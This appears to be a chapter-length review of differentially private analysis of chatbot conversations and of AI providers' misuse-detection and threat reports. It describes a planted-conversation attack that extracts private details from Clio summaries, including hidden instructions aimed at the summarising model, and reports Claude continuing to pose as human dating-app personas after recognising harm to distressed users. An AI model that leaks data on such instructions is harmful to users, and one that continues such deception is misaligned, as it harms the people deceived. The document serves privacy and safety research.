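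People might also change what they ask if they know such reports exist. Mehta suggests that narrow or stigmatising cluster descriptions could discourage people from seeking help with addiction, domestic violence, immigration problems or reporting misconduct at work. This is plausible, but *CanaryBench* did not measure it. Withholding results about vulnerable groups can also harm them, since a provider that never looks at how its model answers them may not notice that the model is serving them badly. Anthropic leaves these decisions to the people who design and approve each study, and its threat model contains no criteria for making them.

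## Differential privacy and what it costs

Clio's filters depend on models detecting private details and on a threshold that an attacker can meet with planted conversations. Differential privacy instead adds random noise to an analysis. This limits how much anyone can learn from the results about a single record, even if they planted all the others. The noise also hides real patterns, especially small ones. Much of the evidence on how much it hides comes from Google's system Urania.

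### What the definition promises

Let $x$ be a set of conversations, and let $x'$ be the same set with one conversation more or one fewer. Let $M$ be an analysis that involves some randomness, so that two runs on the same conversations can give different results. $M$ is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set $E$ of possible results,

$$\Pr[M(x) \in E] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(x') \in E] + \delta$$

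Suppose the one conversation comes from a woman asking about her epilepsy medication, and $E$ is the set of reports that contain a cluster about epilepsy. With ε = 0.1, and ignoring δ, her conversation can raise or lower the probability of such a report by at most about 10%, because $e^{0.1}$ is about 1.1. A smaller ε gives a tighter limit. The δ allows for rare results that break the limit, and analysts set it very low, for example at one in 100,000.

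The attack in *CLIOPATRA* shows why noise helps. The attacker planted 49 conversations, so a cluster with a minimum size of 50 appeared only if the target's conversation joined it. Suppose the software adds a random whole number to each cluster's size before it applies the minimum. With a standard kind of noise, the discrete Laplace distribution, and ε = 1, a cluster of 50 appears 73% of the time and a cluster of 49 appears 27% of the time. Seeing the cluster is then evidence that the target's conversation joined it, but not proof. The first figure is $e$ (about 2.72) times the second, which is the largest ratio that differential privacy allows at this ε.

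The strength of the clue depends on ε. In the table, an attacker starts out believing there is a 10% chance that a particular conversation is in the data. The last column gives the highest probability the attacker could justify after seeing the published results, again ignoring δ.

| ε | Largest factor ($e^{\varepsilon}$) | Attacker's 10% can rise to at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 1.04 | 10.4% |
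| 1 | 2.7 | 23% |
| 5 | 148 | 94% |
| 14 | 1.2 million | 99.999% |
| 25 | 72 billion | practically 100% |

These are worst cases, and most real attacks do less well. But at an ε of 5 or more, the guarantee alone rules out very little. It is also weaker against an attacker who knows the conversation is in the data and wants to learn its contents. Changing a conversation amounts to removing one and adding another, so the factor can be as large as $e^{2\varepsilon}$.

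Differential privacy limits only what a person's own conversation adds to the results, so it does not hide facts about groups. If a study finds that nearly everyone who asks about a certain drug has epilepsy, a colleague who knows that a woman takes the drug can guess her illness, even if she has never used a chatbot.

### Why budgets add up

Most studies involve several calculations. If two calculations on the same conversations have budgets of ε₁ and ε₂, one conversation can multiply the probability of a given pair of results by up to $e^{\varepsilon_1} \times e^{\varepsilon_2}$, or $e^{\varepsilon_1 + \varepsilon_2}$. The budgets therefore add, and so do the δs. This property, called composition, is why specialists speak of a privacy budget that an analyst can use up.

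Privacy budgets do not accumulate when each calculation uses a different group of conversations, because each conversation then affects only one result. Counting keywords in each of 1,000 clusters uses no more of the privacy budget than counting them in one, provided that no conversation is in two clusters.

Post-processing a private result uses no more of the privacy budget, as long as the people or models doing it don't go back to the conversations. A model can turn private counts into a paragraph, translate it or sort it under headings. Hidden instructions in a planted conversation can't make the model reveal someone's illness if it receives only the private counts.

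### How Urania works

Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *URANIA*, presented the system in June 2025 as a differentially private counterpart to Clio. It processes conversations as follows:

1. A model summarises each conversation in up to 20 words, and an embedding model converts the summary into coordinates, much as in Clio.
2. A noisy version of k-means finds cluster centres, with a budget of ε_c and a small δ_c. Urania assigns each conversation to the nearest centre but never releases the assignments.
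3. Urania adds noise to the size of each cluster, with a budget of ε_size, and drops clusters whose noisy size is below a cut-off.
4. It samples conversations from each remaining cluster, and a model chooses up to five keywords for each one from a fixed list of about 200.
5. It counts the keywords in each cluster, adds noise to every count with a budget of ε_hist, and keeps the keywords with the highest noisy counts.
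6. A model writes a title and description for the cluster from those keywords alone.

Steps 2, 3 and 5 all use the same conversations and release something about them, so by composition the total budget is

$$\varepsilon = \varepsilon_c + \varepsilon_{\text{hist}} + \varepsilon_{\text{size}}$$

with δ = δ_c. Step 5 covers thousands of clusters, but ε_hist counts only once because each conversation is in a single cluster. Step 6 is post-processing and costs nothing. Steps 1 and 4 release nothing on their own.

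The keyword list could itself leak private information, for example if it included the name of a small company that only one user had mentioned. Liu and colleagues therefore either took the list from a public dataset, WildChat, or built it from the private conversations with a further privacy budget of ε = 1. The second option adapts better to new topics but raises the total ε.

Urania's guarantee does not depend on a model recognising what is private, because a name that is not on the list cannot reach the description, however badly the models perform.

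### How much noise the keywords get

Removing one conversation can lower five keyword counts by one each. Urania hides a change of that size by adding noise with a scale of 5/ε_hist to every count. The scale is roughly the average distance between the noisy count and the true one. It is 1.25 when ε_hist = 4 and 5 when ε_hist = 1.

Suppose one keyword appears three times in a cluster and nearly all of the other 200 do not appear at all. At a noise scale of 1.25, about 6% of the absent keywords, or 12, get a noisy count of three or more. At a scale of 5, about 30% do, or 60 keywords, so the real keyword can't be picked out from them. A keyword that appears 30 times would usually stand out even at the larger scale, because the highest noisy count among 200 absent keywords is typically about 25.

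The amount of noise doesn't depend on the cluster's size, so an error of 5 can obscure a count of 3 but hardly affects a count of 3,000. Providers with very large datasets can therefore use a small ε and still describe common activities accurately. A larger dataset doesn't make it easier to measure a rare harm that occurs in a handful of conversations, unless the number of those conversations grows too.

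Allowing only one keyword per conversation instead of five would cut the noise to a fifth. But a single keyword such as "medication" gives much less detail about a conversation, so the summaries would probably become vaguer.

### What Urania loses

Liu and colleagues tested Urania on the public dataset LMSYS-Chat-1M. For comparison, they built a simplified version of Clio without privacy protections and measured what share of its topics appeared in Urania's summaries. The totals in the table include 1 for cluster sizes and 1 for the keyword list. The last column shows how often a model preferred the private summary of a conversation to the non-private one.

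| Setting, as Liu and colleagues label it | ε_c | ε_hist | Total ε | Topic coverage | Judge preferred private summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very low privacy | 10 | 5 | 17 | 0.723 | 62% |
| Low privacy | 8 | 4 | 14 | 0.461 | 65% |
| Medium privacy | 4 | 2 | 8 | 0.271 | 69% |
| High privacy | 2 | 1 | 5 | 0.078 | 64% |
| No noise | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ | 0.907 | not tested |

Describing clusters through a fixed list of keywords loses about 9% of topics even without noise. Privacy protection causes the rest of the loss. At the "high privacy" setting, Urania missed more than 90% of topics, even though that setting's total ε of 5 is a weak guarantee.

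The number of clusters fell from about 3,700 at the loosest privacy setting to about 300 at the tightest. Liu and colleagues mainly blame the private version of k-means, which finds fewer usable centres as the privacy budget shrinks and places some centres so far from the data that no conversations are assigned to them. Between the two loosest settings, the number of clusters fell by 11% but coverage fell by 36%. The lost clusters may therefore have contained particular kinds of conversation, though the researchers could not tell which.

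Better keywords help somewhat. In the "low privacy" setting, coverage was 0.589 when a model proposed the keywords and 0.461 when software chose them from word frequencies. That gain is smaller than the coverage lost by moving to the next tighter setting.

The judge chose the private summaries in 62% to 70% of comparisons across all the versions tested, but this probably isn't good news, because neither kind of summary described the conversations well. When a model scored the summaries separately from 1 to 5, both kinds averaged below 1.4, with the private ones slightly higher.

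Liu and colleagues suspect that model judges favor broad titles because such titles seem comprehensive. In one example, a user asked whether the assistant spoke Russian. The non-private title was "Russian Language Support and Communication", and the private one was "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology". The word "Russian" may not have been on the keyword list. The private title would not help an analyst who wanted to know which languages people use.

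The similarity in meaning between each private summary and the nearest non-private one also stayed high at every setting. It was highest at the tightest setting, where topic coverage was lowest. This measure cannot detect missing topics because it is computed only for the private summaries that Urania produced. Topic coverage is therefore the most useful of these results for anyone who wants to find unfamiliar behaviour.

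### Urania under attack

Liu and colleagues also tested whether a detector could tell from the published summaries if a sensitive conversation was in the data. They ran Urania and its non-private version 200 times each on about 100 invented conversations, adding one about a medical topic in half the runs. The detector scored 0.53 against Urania and 0.58 against the non-private version, where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect detection. With only 200 runs, a gap of 0.05 could easily be due to chance. Urania's total ε in this test was 21, so its formal privacy guarantee was very weak.

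*CLIOPATRA* reports a harder test, in which the researchers ran their planted-conversation attack on a version of Urania. They made this version as vulnerable as they could by using the list of possible diseases as its keyword list. The table shows how often the attacker was right after finding a disease in the output.

| | Qwen | Gemma | Llama | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urania, ε = 25 | 51% | 15% | 35% | 48% |
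| Urania, ε = 50 | 100% | 71% | 58% | 65% |
| Clio | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

At ε = 25, Urania often printed the name of a disease that nobody in the cluster had mentioned, because noise had pushed it to the top of the counts. The attacker could not tell these false answers from true ones. At ε = 50 the noise was much lower, and with Qwen models the attacker was always right again.

The definition of differential privacy does not explain Urania's success against the attack at ε = 25, because that budget lets one conversation make a result up to 72 billion times as likely. A better attack could therefore succeed without violating the guarantee. The researchers chose such large budgets to compare Urania with Clio's auditor, and they note that real deployments typically do not use them. The test is good evidence that even a little noise disrupts this attack, but not that ε = 25 is safe.

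### Choosing the categories in advance

Urania uses much of its privacy budget to find clusters. An analyst who already knows which categories to count can use the whole budget for counting. *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (Razeghi, 2026) takes this approach with DP-SPIN, a method that fixes a list of concepts before it processes any private records. It gives each record a total weight of at most 1, spread over a few of these concepts. A complaint about a bank might get a weight of 0.6 for incorrect information on a credit report and 0.4 for identity theft.

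DP-SPIN adds up the weights for each concept, adds noise, and releases the concepts with the highest noisy totals (ten in the main experiments). Razeghi calls this list a semantic plan. A model writes the report from the plan alone, and software rejects any draft that mentions a concept outside the plan, gets a number wrong or reverses a comparison. This check is useful because a private summary can still be false. Urania, for instance, can publish a cluster that contains no conversations if noise lifts its size above the cut-off. Urania then gives the cluster random keywords, and a model writes a plausible description.

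Because one record can change the totals by at most 1 overall, the noise can have a scale of 1/ε instead of 5/ε. This gain is partly offset because a record that spreads its weight over several concepts adds less to each. The clearer advantage is that the concepts stay the same, so an analyst can compare this month's totals with last month's, whereas two runs of Urania would produce different clusters.

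Razeghi tested DP-SPIN on financial complaints, beauty product reviews and restaurant reviews, but not on chatbot conversations. When DP-SPIN added noise to all the totals before choosing the top ten, it kept most of the weight of the true top ten. A model scored how faithfully summaries reflected the private data their writer received. At ε = 1, DP-SPIN's summaries scored between 4.67 and 5 out of 5, and those from Razeghi's own version of Urania scored between 3.67 and 4. Summaries based on simple private counts of fixed keywords or categories scored 5 on all three datasets. Most of the benefit may therefore come from fixing the categories, though each score is an average of only three summaries.

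*SHIP* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) goes further and asks analysts to write down their questions first. A model identifies which attributes the questions involve, such as the topic of a conversation and the kind of answer the user wanted. The system builds a hierarchy of categories for each attribute, partly from the private data and partly from a model's general knowledge, which supplies categories too rare to be detected once noise is added. It then releases a table of invented rows whose combinations of categories roughly match the real ones. Analysts can query this table as often as they like without further privacy loss, because the queries are post-processing.

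On WildChat, a model using only SHIP's table answered 53% to 63% of factual questions correctly at privacy budgets from 1 to 10, compared with 6% to 7% using only Urania's output. The test puts Urania at a disadvantage because Urania was designed to describe themes, not to answer detailed questions about combinations of attributes. The reference answers also used three-level hierarchies, as SHIP does, which Chen and colleagues acknowledge may have favoured their system. SHIP did best at the tightest budget, so differences of several percentage points in this test are probably not effects of privacy.

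Fixing the questions in advance brings back the weakness of top-down checks, which can miss categories the analyst overlooked. SHIP's private discovery step helps find such categories when they are common, but not when they are rare. It was also poor at recovering long sequences of topics within a conversation, because each full sequence was rare even when the individual topics were common.

### Google's study of image generation

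In November 2026, Google published *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026), which used Urania to analyse 2.1 million Gemini conversations from early 2026 in which people generated or edited images with Google's Nano Banana models. The researchers did not look at any images or individual prompts. Urania clustered the conversations and answered yes-or-no questions about each one, such as whether the user wanted to remove an object or change the lighting.

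The total budget for all the published statistics was ε ≤ 0.04 with δ = 0, more than 100 times smaller than in Urania's "high privacy" tests. Part of the explanation is the amount of data, since a large cluster can absorb a lot of noise. Another part is sampling. Each conversation had an independent chance of entering the study, so an attacker could not be sure that a target's conversation was in the sample at all. If that chance is $p$ and the analysis of the sample has a budget of ε, the budget for the whole pool of conversations is

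$$\varepsilon' = \ln\left(1 + p\,(e^{\varepsilon} - 1)\right)$$

With a sampling rate of 1%, for example, an analysis with ε = 1.6 would have an overall budget of about 0.04. Tucker-Ray and colleagues do not give the sampling rate in their privacy accounting, so readers cannot work out how much noise the results contain. The protection from sampling also requires Google to keep secret which conversations it sampled.

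The study describes about 800 clusters, many with far more specific titles than those in the 2025 tests. Examples include "Crying with Celebrities at Night in Convenience Stores" and "Product Image Editing: Focus on White Backgrounds". Other clusters covered floor plans, restaurant menus and diagrams of chemical reactions. Nearly 80% of conversations in the social and viral clusters involved people in the image. Requests for memes or absurd humour were surprisingly rare. In those clusters, users were about twice as likely to start again with much the same prompt as to ask for a small change.

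The number of clusters in each category does not show how common each use was. The social and viral category has 375 clusters and education has 64, but the researchers kept only the recreational clusters that matched trends they had already found in the press and on social media. Unfamiliar recreational uses could therefore have appeared in Urania's output without reaching the published results.

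The study also ranks countries by how often conversations included precise instructions about where to put things in an image. The rate was 32.2% in Malaysia and 28.1% in the United States, which came tenth. The countries ranked sixth to tenth are only half a percentage point apart, and the tables give no margins of error, so their order means little.

The privacy rules did not allow anyone to check the labels against real conversations, so Tucker-Ray and colleagues treat the results as directional, not precise. They cite the earlier preference for private summaries as evidence of Urania's quality, but that preference came from model judges that gave both kinds of summary very low scores. The specific titles are better evidence that Urania can work well on a large dataset, at least for popular activities.

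### What the provider can still see

Differential privacy limits what people can learn from published results, but it does not stop a provider's staff from reading the original conversations. Urania's models process those conversations before the system adds any noise to the results, so users have to trust Google to run the analysis as described and keep the intermediate data from its employees.

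*Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) describes another Google system that reduces this need for trust. A user's device encrypts the data before uploading it and attaches a list of permitted processing steps. The data can be decrypted only inside secure hardware, which protects its memory from the operator and can prove which program it is running. The permitted steps specify ε, δ and how many times an analysis may use each upload. Google publishes the code and keeps a public log of approved programs, so outsiders can check that the system adds noise to any results before they leave the hardware.

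Google Research's *Toward provably private insights into AI use* describes how the system is already used in Recorder, a Pixel phone app that transcribes speech. Its developers wanted to know whether people were recording reminders, notes to themselves or business meetings. A model inside the secure hardware labels each transcript, and the developers see only noisy counts of the labels.

Cheu and colleagues acknowledge that an operator might still learn something from the length of the encrypted data or from how long processing takes. Users also have to trust the maker of the hardware. Outsiders can verify the privacy budget, but not whether the model labelled the transcripts correctly.

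### One conversation or one person

The guarantees for Urania and for Google's image study cover one conversation, but most people have more than one. If someone has $k$ conversations in the data, removing all of them can change the probability of a result by a factor of up to $e^{k\varepsilon}$. In the image study, a person with 50 conversations has an effective ε of up to 2 instead of 0.04. In Urania's "high privacy" setting, two conversations raise it from 5 to 10, so removing both could change the probability of a result by a factor of up to about 22,000.

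The people who use a model most therefore get the weakest protection. If the woman with epilepsy asked about her medication every week for a year, each conversation would add to the evidence about her. Someone who asked once would be much better protected, even though the same published budget covers both.

Urania cannot provide user-level protection with just a small change to its noise. Its privacy budget for keywords counts only once because each conversation is in one cluster, but one person's conversations may be in dozens of clusters and can shift several cluster centres. Liu and colleagues leave user-level protection as an open problem.

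For fixed concepts, DP-SPIN adds up each user's weights and scales them down if their total exceeds a limit, $B$. Removing a user then changes the overall totals by at most $B$, however many records that user has, so noise with a scale of $B/\varepsilon$ is enough. With $B = 1$, someone who wrote 40 reviews counts for no more than someone who wrote one. Raising $B$ to 10 would preserve more of what frequent reviewers wrote but make the noise ten times larger.

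In Razeghi's user-level tests on product and restaurant reviews, with each user's contribution capped at $B = 1$, adding noise to all the totals preserved nearly all the weight of the leading concepts. The loss might be greater for chatbots if a few heavy users account for much of the activity. The cap also moves the study from counting conversations towards counting people, since nobody can add more than 1 to the totals.

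Google's secure-hardware system originally protected each upload separately, and Cheu and colleagues planned to make the protected unit more flexible. In slides for a USENIX conference in June 2026, Google gave a user-level ε of 1 for discovering which labels to count. If an attacker initially thinks there is a 10% chance that someone's data is included, this step can raise that estimate to at most 23%, however many recordings the person has made.

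## Finding coordinated misuse and publishing threat reports

Privacy protections can also hide people who break a provider's rules, so Anthropic looks for them with safety runs of Clio. Providers find other misuse through tips and checks on individual accounts, and they describe some cases in threat-disruption reports. These reports are good evidence that a kind of misuse exists and of how it worked, but they cannot show how common it is.

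### What changes in a safety run

A safety run omits the aggregation threshold and the audit of cluster descriptions, and a few authorised staff can trace its results to accounts. In the cases Tamkin and colleagues describe, designated members of Anthropic's Trust and Safety team could also read flagged conversations in a secure environment.

Dropping the minimum size matters because one account can do a lot of damage. In a case Anthropic published in September 2026, a single account produced articles for about 70 fake news sites. A research run would discard a cluster containing only that account's conversations, however many there were.

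People have to review the clusters because Clio groups conversations by meaning, and innocent users can ask for much the same thing as abusers. A shop owner who wants a list of search keywords may end up in a cluster with spammers. If software banned every account in the cluster, the shop owner would lose access. Human review makes that mistake less likely, but it also means someone may read the shop owner's conversation.

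Safety runs can also miss misuse because they leave out certain accounts, including those of trusted organisations whose conversations Anthropic does not store under zero-retention agreements. In 2026 Anthropic investigated a platform that served virologists in countries where Claude is not available and used a zero-retention service to hide what its users were asking. The investigation began with a single exchange rather than a cluster, when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application.

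### Three patterns that single conversations did not reveal

Tamkin and colleagues describe three cases from 2024 in which Clio drew attention to groups of accounts. One of these groups was the network that generated search-engine keywords, where no single conversation broke the rules.

In another case, many accounts used an identical, complex prompt to get Claude to take part in sexually explicit role-play. Each conversation did break Anthropic's rules, but the company generally does not remove an account for one such violation. It removed these accounts because they were working together.

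In the remaining case, several accounts had a large amount of traffic that suggested policy violations. Investigators concluded that the account holders were reselling access to Claude without permission. A reseller's customers might ask only ordinary questions, so someone reading a few of the conversations could easily miss the problem.

Several of these groups varied the format of their requests enough to evade software that looks for matching text. Clio still grouped the requests because it compares their meanings. But similar meanings do not prove that accounts are working together. Hundreds of strangers might copy the same role-play prompt from a forum and form much the same cluster as one person with hundreds of accounts. In all three cases, Anthropic investigated the accounts further before deciding that they had broken its rules.

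### A product launch and an election

Anthropic also used Clio when it expected new kinds of misuse but did not know what they would be. In October 2024 it released a version of Claude that could operate a computer. Claude picked out conversations in which it had used a computer, and Clio clustered a large sample of them. The Trust and Safety team used the clusters to refine its safeguards and to act against some accounts.

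Before the US elections that year, staff reviewed clusters of conversations about politics and voting. When a cluster looked suspicious, they often ran Clio again on a narrower set of conversations, then read a limited number of them and removed accounts where necessary.

The two examples show that Clio can help a small team decide what to read during a busy period, but neither is strong evidence that it finds harms nobody had thought of. Tamkin and colleagues do not name an unforeseen harm from the computer-use launch. Most of the election activity that Anthropic removed was campaign work its rules already prohibited, so a classifier for campaign material could probably have found much of it.

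### Checking classifiers against clusters

Clusters can also show where a provider's classifiers make mistakes. Tamkin and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet give each conversation in a random sample from Claude.ai a concern score from 1 to 5. For each cluster, they compared the average score with the share of conversations that Anthropic's safety classifiers had flagged.

The two measures had a correlation of 0.71, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. Squaring 0.71 gives about 0.5, so differences in concern accounted for roughly half the variation in flag rates between clusters. The rest came from disagreement between the classifiers and Claude, or from chance in small clusters. Averages tend to agree better than individual judgements, so 0.71 probably overstates how closely the two methods agreed about particular conversations.

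The researchers then looked at clusters where the two measures disagreed:

| Type of disagreement | Examples |
|---|---|
| Many flags but low concern (possible false alarms) | Job applications and CVs; programming questions about networks or security; combat statistics for Dungeons & Dragons creatures; choosing a profile picture |
| Few flags but high concern (possible misses) | Translations of sexually explicit text; role-play described as unconstrained, with 31% flagged; an "uncensored" novel with extreme sex and violence, with 60% flagged |

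Some of the false alarms probably occur because CVs contain many personal details, as do attempts to track or target someone, which Anthropic prohibits. A classifier that has learned to look for personal details could confuse the two. Many people want help with job applications, so even a small error rate on that topic could produce many false flags and distort a prevalence estimate.

Some of the conversations in that cluster may have been within the rules, so the 31% figure does not mean the classifiers missed 69% of violations. Claude may also have refused some of the requests the classifiers missed, so a missed conversation was not necessarily a successful attempt to misuse Claude.

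This method assumes Claude's concern scores are correct. Those scores matched human reviewers' rankings well in the 2024 tests, but they are still a model's judgements. If Claude and the classifiers both miss a harm, its cluster gets a low concern score and few flags, so nothing prompts anyone to investigate.

### From first signal to published report

Anthropic found the account linked to the network of 70 fake news sites while it was already investigating influence operations, which are covert attempts to manipulate public opinion. Anthropic does not describe any clustering step. One sign of coordination was visible on the public web, where the sites published almost identical articles about the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo within three minutes of each other.

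Investigators then found from hosting records that all the sites ran behind one shared deployment, which tied them to a single Claude account. The account was used to rewrite real news stories with different political slants for different countries and to invent journalists to sign them. About 320 fake accounts on X promoted the rewritten stories.

Anthropic attributed the operation to a French digital advertising agency that appeared to sell its services to whoever paid. Anthropic could not identify the customers and found no evidence that a government was directing the work. Some evidence, including the early followers of the network's accounts on X, pointed to an interest in the Congolese conflict, but only 318 of at least 8,913 articles, or less than 4%, were about Congo.

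Anthropic estimated the network's reach using the six-category Breakout Scale. Category One is for content that stays within one community on one platform, and higher categories mean wider exposure. Investigators rated this network Category Two because it used several platforms but attracted little attention outside its own accounts. Anthropic banned the account and the organisation, built new detection methods from what it learned, and published a sample of the sites so that other companies could look for them.

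For most of its influence cases, Anthropic gives the source of the first signal only in general terms:

| Operation | How Anthropic found it | Breakout category |
|---|---|---|
| Pro-Russian radio and news in the Central African Republic | Tip from an investigative group | Four |
| Fake news sites run for paying clients | Ongoing investigations | Two |
| Election manipulation platform aimed at Malaysia | Internal detections | Two |
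| Articles and scripts for Russian state media | Internal detections | None given |
| Three Iranian state-aligned propaganda operations | Internal investigations | Three |
| Fake news for rural Bangladesh | Internal investigations | Three |
| Impersonation and propaganda linked to an Iranian opposition group | Internal investigations | Two |
| Political posts in Kenya | Tip from OpenAI | One |
| Campaign linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates | Internal investigations | Three |

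"Internal detections" could mean classifiers, clusters, payment records or something else. Two of the nine cases began with outside tips, so Anthropic's own systems missed at least some operations before someone else noticed them. After the first signal, most of the work Anthropic describes concerned particular accounts and public sources. Investigators read what the operators had written, matched it to published posts and looked for shared infrastructure.

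The last step before publication is deciding what to leave out. In its biological cases, Anthropic withheld the names of research institutions and countries, and some of the biological agents and techniques. The people involved were working scientists, and the company does not assert that they intended harm.

### Deception that no single chat revealed

A network of dating apps shows more clearly why investigators need to look across conversations. According to Anthropic, a studio in China used Claude to build more than 20 apps and to play most of the people on them, although the apps advertised their service as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 AI personas talked with at least 25,000 people.

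The studio also hired real people, who accounted for about a quarter of the profiles users saw. They handled video calls and other tasks that Claude could not perform, which made the apps seem genuine. Users had to pay once they used up their allowance of messages and matches.

The instructions to Claude looked like those for an ordinary role-play or companion product. A classifier that read one conversation at a time might reasonably put each conversation in one of those categories, because the payments and false advertising did not appear in the chat. In a few sampled cases, including when users disclosed a serious illness or acute distress, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning but continued to play its part.

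Anthropic does not say that a Clio cluster exposed the apps. It says broader checks for account abuse often catch accounts in this kind of network, because the accounts use shared services that resell or disguise access. Like Clio, those checks look for patterns across accounts, but they use registration and traffic data instead of the meaning of conversations. Anthropic passed relevant findings to other AI companies whose models the studio had used, and to Apple and Google, which run the main app stores.

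### The reports of September and October 2026

The examples of the dating apps and the nine influence operations come from the report Anthropic released on 10 September 2026. *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (Constantin, 2026) describes it as the company's most detailed account of misuse. The report covers activity Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas: cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, scams and fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons, and illicit distillation. Distillation means training one model on another's answers, and Anthropic considers it illicit when a company does it covertly and without permission.

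Anthropic describes the cases as the most notable and novel activity it has found, and warns that they "aren't typical misuse." They range from a consultant in Mali who used Claude to help build a surveillance system covering about 25 million SIM cards to one person in Kenya who generated political posts in batches of 50 that reached no real audience.

OpenAI followed on 8 October with *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations*, about one Russian and one Iranian influence operation. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the Russian operators used a front organisation in Latin America called the Social Research Center. The centre's local employees apparently did not know whom they were working for, and much of its published material seemed to be their own research. The operators used ChatGPT to create fake leaked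 documents and scripts for audio recordings, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation. Some of their claims spread widely enough to prompt fact-checks and official denials.

The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and pitched articles under their names. OpenAI found nearly 100 articles published or republished in about a dozen outlets between July 2025 and October 2026. One outlet had nearly two million Facebook followers, but that figure does not show how many people read the articles. The operators' AI-written comments on social media received few likes, views or replies.

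*OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (Huo, 2026) reports that the Russian operatives also used ChatGPT to update their bosses. This let OpenAI see campaigns that nobody had previously attributed to Russia, including work done without AI. OpenAI said that both operations closely resembled those from before AI, and that models made some of the work easier.

OpenAI found signs of a connection between the Latin American campaign and Politology, an organisation reportedly descended from the influence operations of Russia's Wagner Group. Anthropic had linked its case in the Central African Republic to the same organisation a month earlier. This overlap makes both attributions more credible, but not as much as two fully independent investigations would, because providers exchange information and rely on some of the same public research.

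### What Google and Microsoft see

Google and Microsoft also publish threat reports, but each company sees a different part of an operation. According to Anthropic, Google's threat tracker earlier in 2026 covered adversarial distillation. Anthropic's own report also has a section on distillation, and both companies describe attempts to copy their models.

Microsoft's July 2026 report described how attackers stole data and delivered malicious software. Anthropic recognised the same method in the work of a Russian espionage operator who had used Claude, and could see the operator building and maintaining tools. Together, the two accounts cover more of the operation than either does alone.

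These differences make it misleading to compare the number of cases in each company's reports, because a higher total does not necessarily mean that a company's products attracted more abuse. Adding the totals could also count the same operation twice, if one company detects the attacks on victims and another detects the misuse of its model.

### What a published case can establish

A single well-documented case, however unusual, can show that a kind of misuse is possible. The dating-app case, for example, showed that AI personas could hold conversations with tens of thousands of people while posing as human, which someone might previously have doubted.

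The evidence is usually best for what happened on the provider's own service, where Anthropic can read what an operator asked for and what Claude wrote. The effects elsewhere are less certain. The software behind the Malaysian election platform recorded millions of views and likes, but Anthropic could not verify the figures because they came from the operator's own tools. The Russian operators' updates to their bosses have a similar weakness, since the operators had a reason to exaggerate their success.

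AI's contribution is also hard to measure. Anthropic argues that several cyber operations would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. This is an informed judgement, but nobody ran the same operations without Claude for comparison. The evidence is clearer when an operator uses Claude for a task they could not do alone. In one surveillance case, an operator who did not speak Arabic used Claude to hold conversations in a Syrian dialect.

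Outsiders can check some of these claims. Anthropic publishes website addresses and account names for many cases, which researchers can compare with archived pages. Its findings about one commercial surveillance vendor matched a brochure that journalists had found in leaked files three years earlier. This can make a threat report easier to verify than a usage study, where nobody outside the provider can see the conversations in a cluster. But readers still depend on the provider's account for most of what happened in the chats.

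### Why case counts give neither a rate nor a trend

Anthropic's first threat report, in March 2025, described one influence operation, and the September 2026 report describes nine. That does not show a ninefold increase. The number of published cases, $C$, depends on four quantities:

$$C = N \times \pi \times d \times s$$

Here $N$ is the number of accounts, $\pi$ is the share that run an operation, $d$ is the share of operations that the provider detects, and $s$ is the share of detected operations that it publishes. For simplicity, the formula assumes one account per operation. A reader who knows only $C$ cannot work out $\pi$. In this invented example, misuse is equally common in both years:

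| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | 10 million | 20 million |
| Share running an operation | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Operations | 100 | 200 |
| Detected | 20 (20%) | 60 (30%) |
| Published | 10 (half) | 6 (one in ten) |

A provider that publishes only its most novel cases could easily publish 40% fewer of them even if the number of operations doubled and the number it detected tripled, because it would stop writing about methods that had become familiar.

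A larger set of cases has the same problem if the provider selects them in the same way. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They gave each account a risk score and found that the share rated medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the second. They concluded that more people are using AI for cyber operations and that their activity is becoming riskier.

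The 832 accounts are only some of those Anthropic banned. Guru and colleagues chose them because their records contained enough detail to match the activity to a standard list of attack techniques. Without knowing how that selection changed over time, readers cannot infer that the number of attackers grew.

The rise in risk could also come from better detection, which the researchers acknowledge may have contributed. Suppose a third of attackers are in the riskier group throughout the year. In the first half, attackers in both groups are equally likely to enter the dataset. In the second half, better detection tools make the riskier attackers about two and a half times as likely to enter it as the others. The riskier group's share of the dataset would then rise from a third to about 56%, even though attackers' behavior hadn't changed.

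There is also some evidence of a real change. Guru and colleagues found that accounts increasingly used Claude for work inside networks the attackers had already entered. But Anthropic's safety classifiers helped identify the accounts and contributed to their risk scores, so improving the classifiers could change both which accounts entered the study and how risky they appeared.

Careless operators are also easier to detect. Those running the three Iranian propaganda operations used virtual private networks and foreign phone numbers to hide their location, then repeatedly told Claude where they were and which institutions they worked for. Operators who kept those details out of the conversation would be harder to identify, so published cases may make operators in general look less competent than they are.

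The countries in these reports partly reflect where investigators look. Of Anthropic's six conventional weapons cases, three were in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. Anthropic does not offer Claude in China or Russia, so any access from there is already a reason to investigate. In its biological work, Anthropic searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. A similar search in other countries might also have found worrying research.

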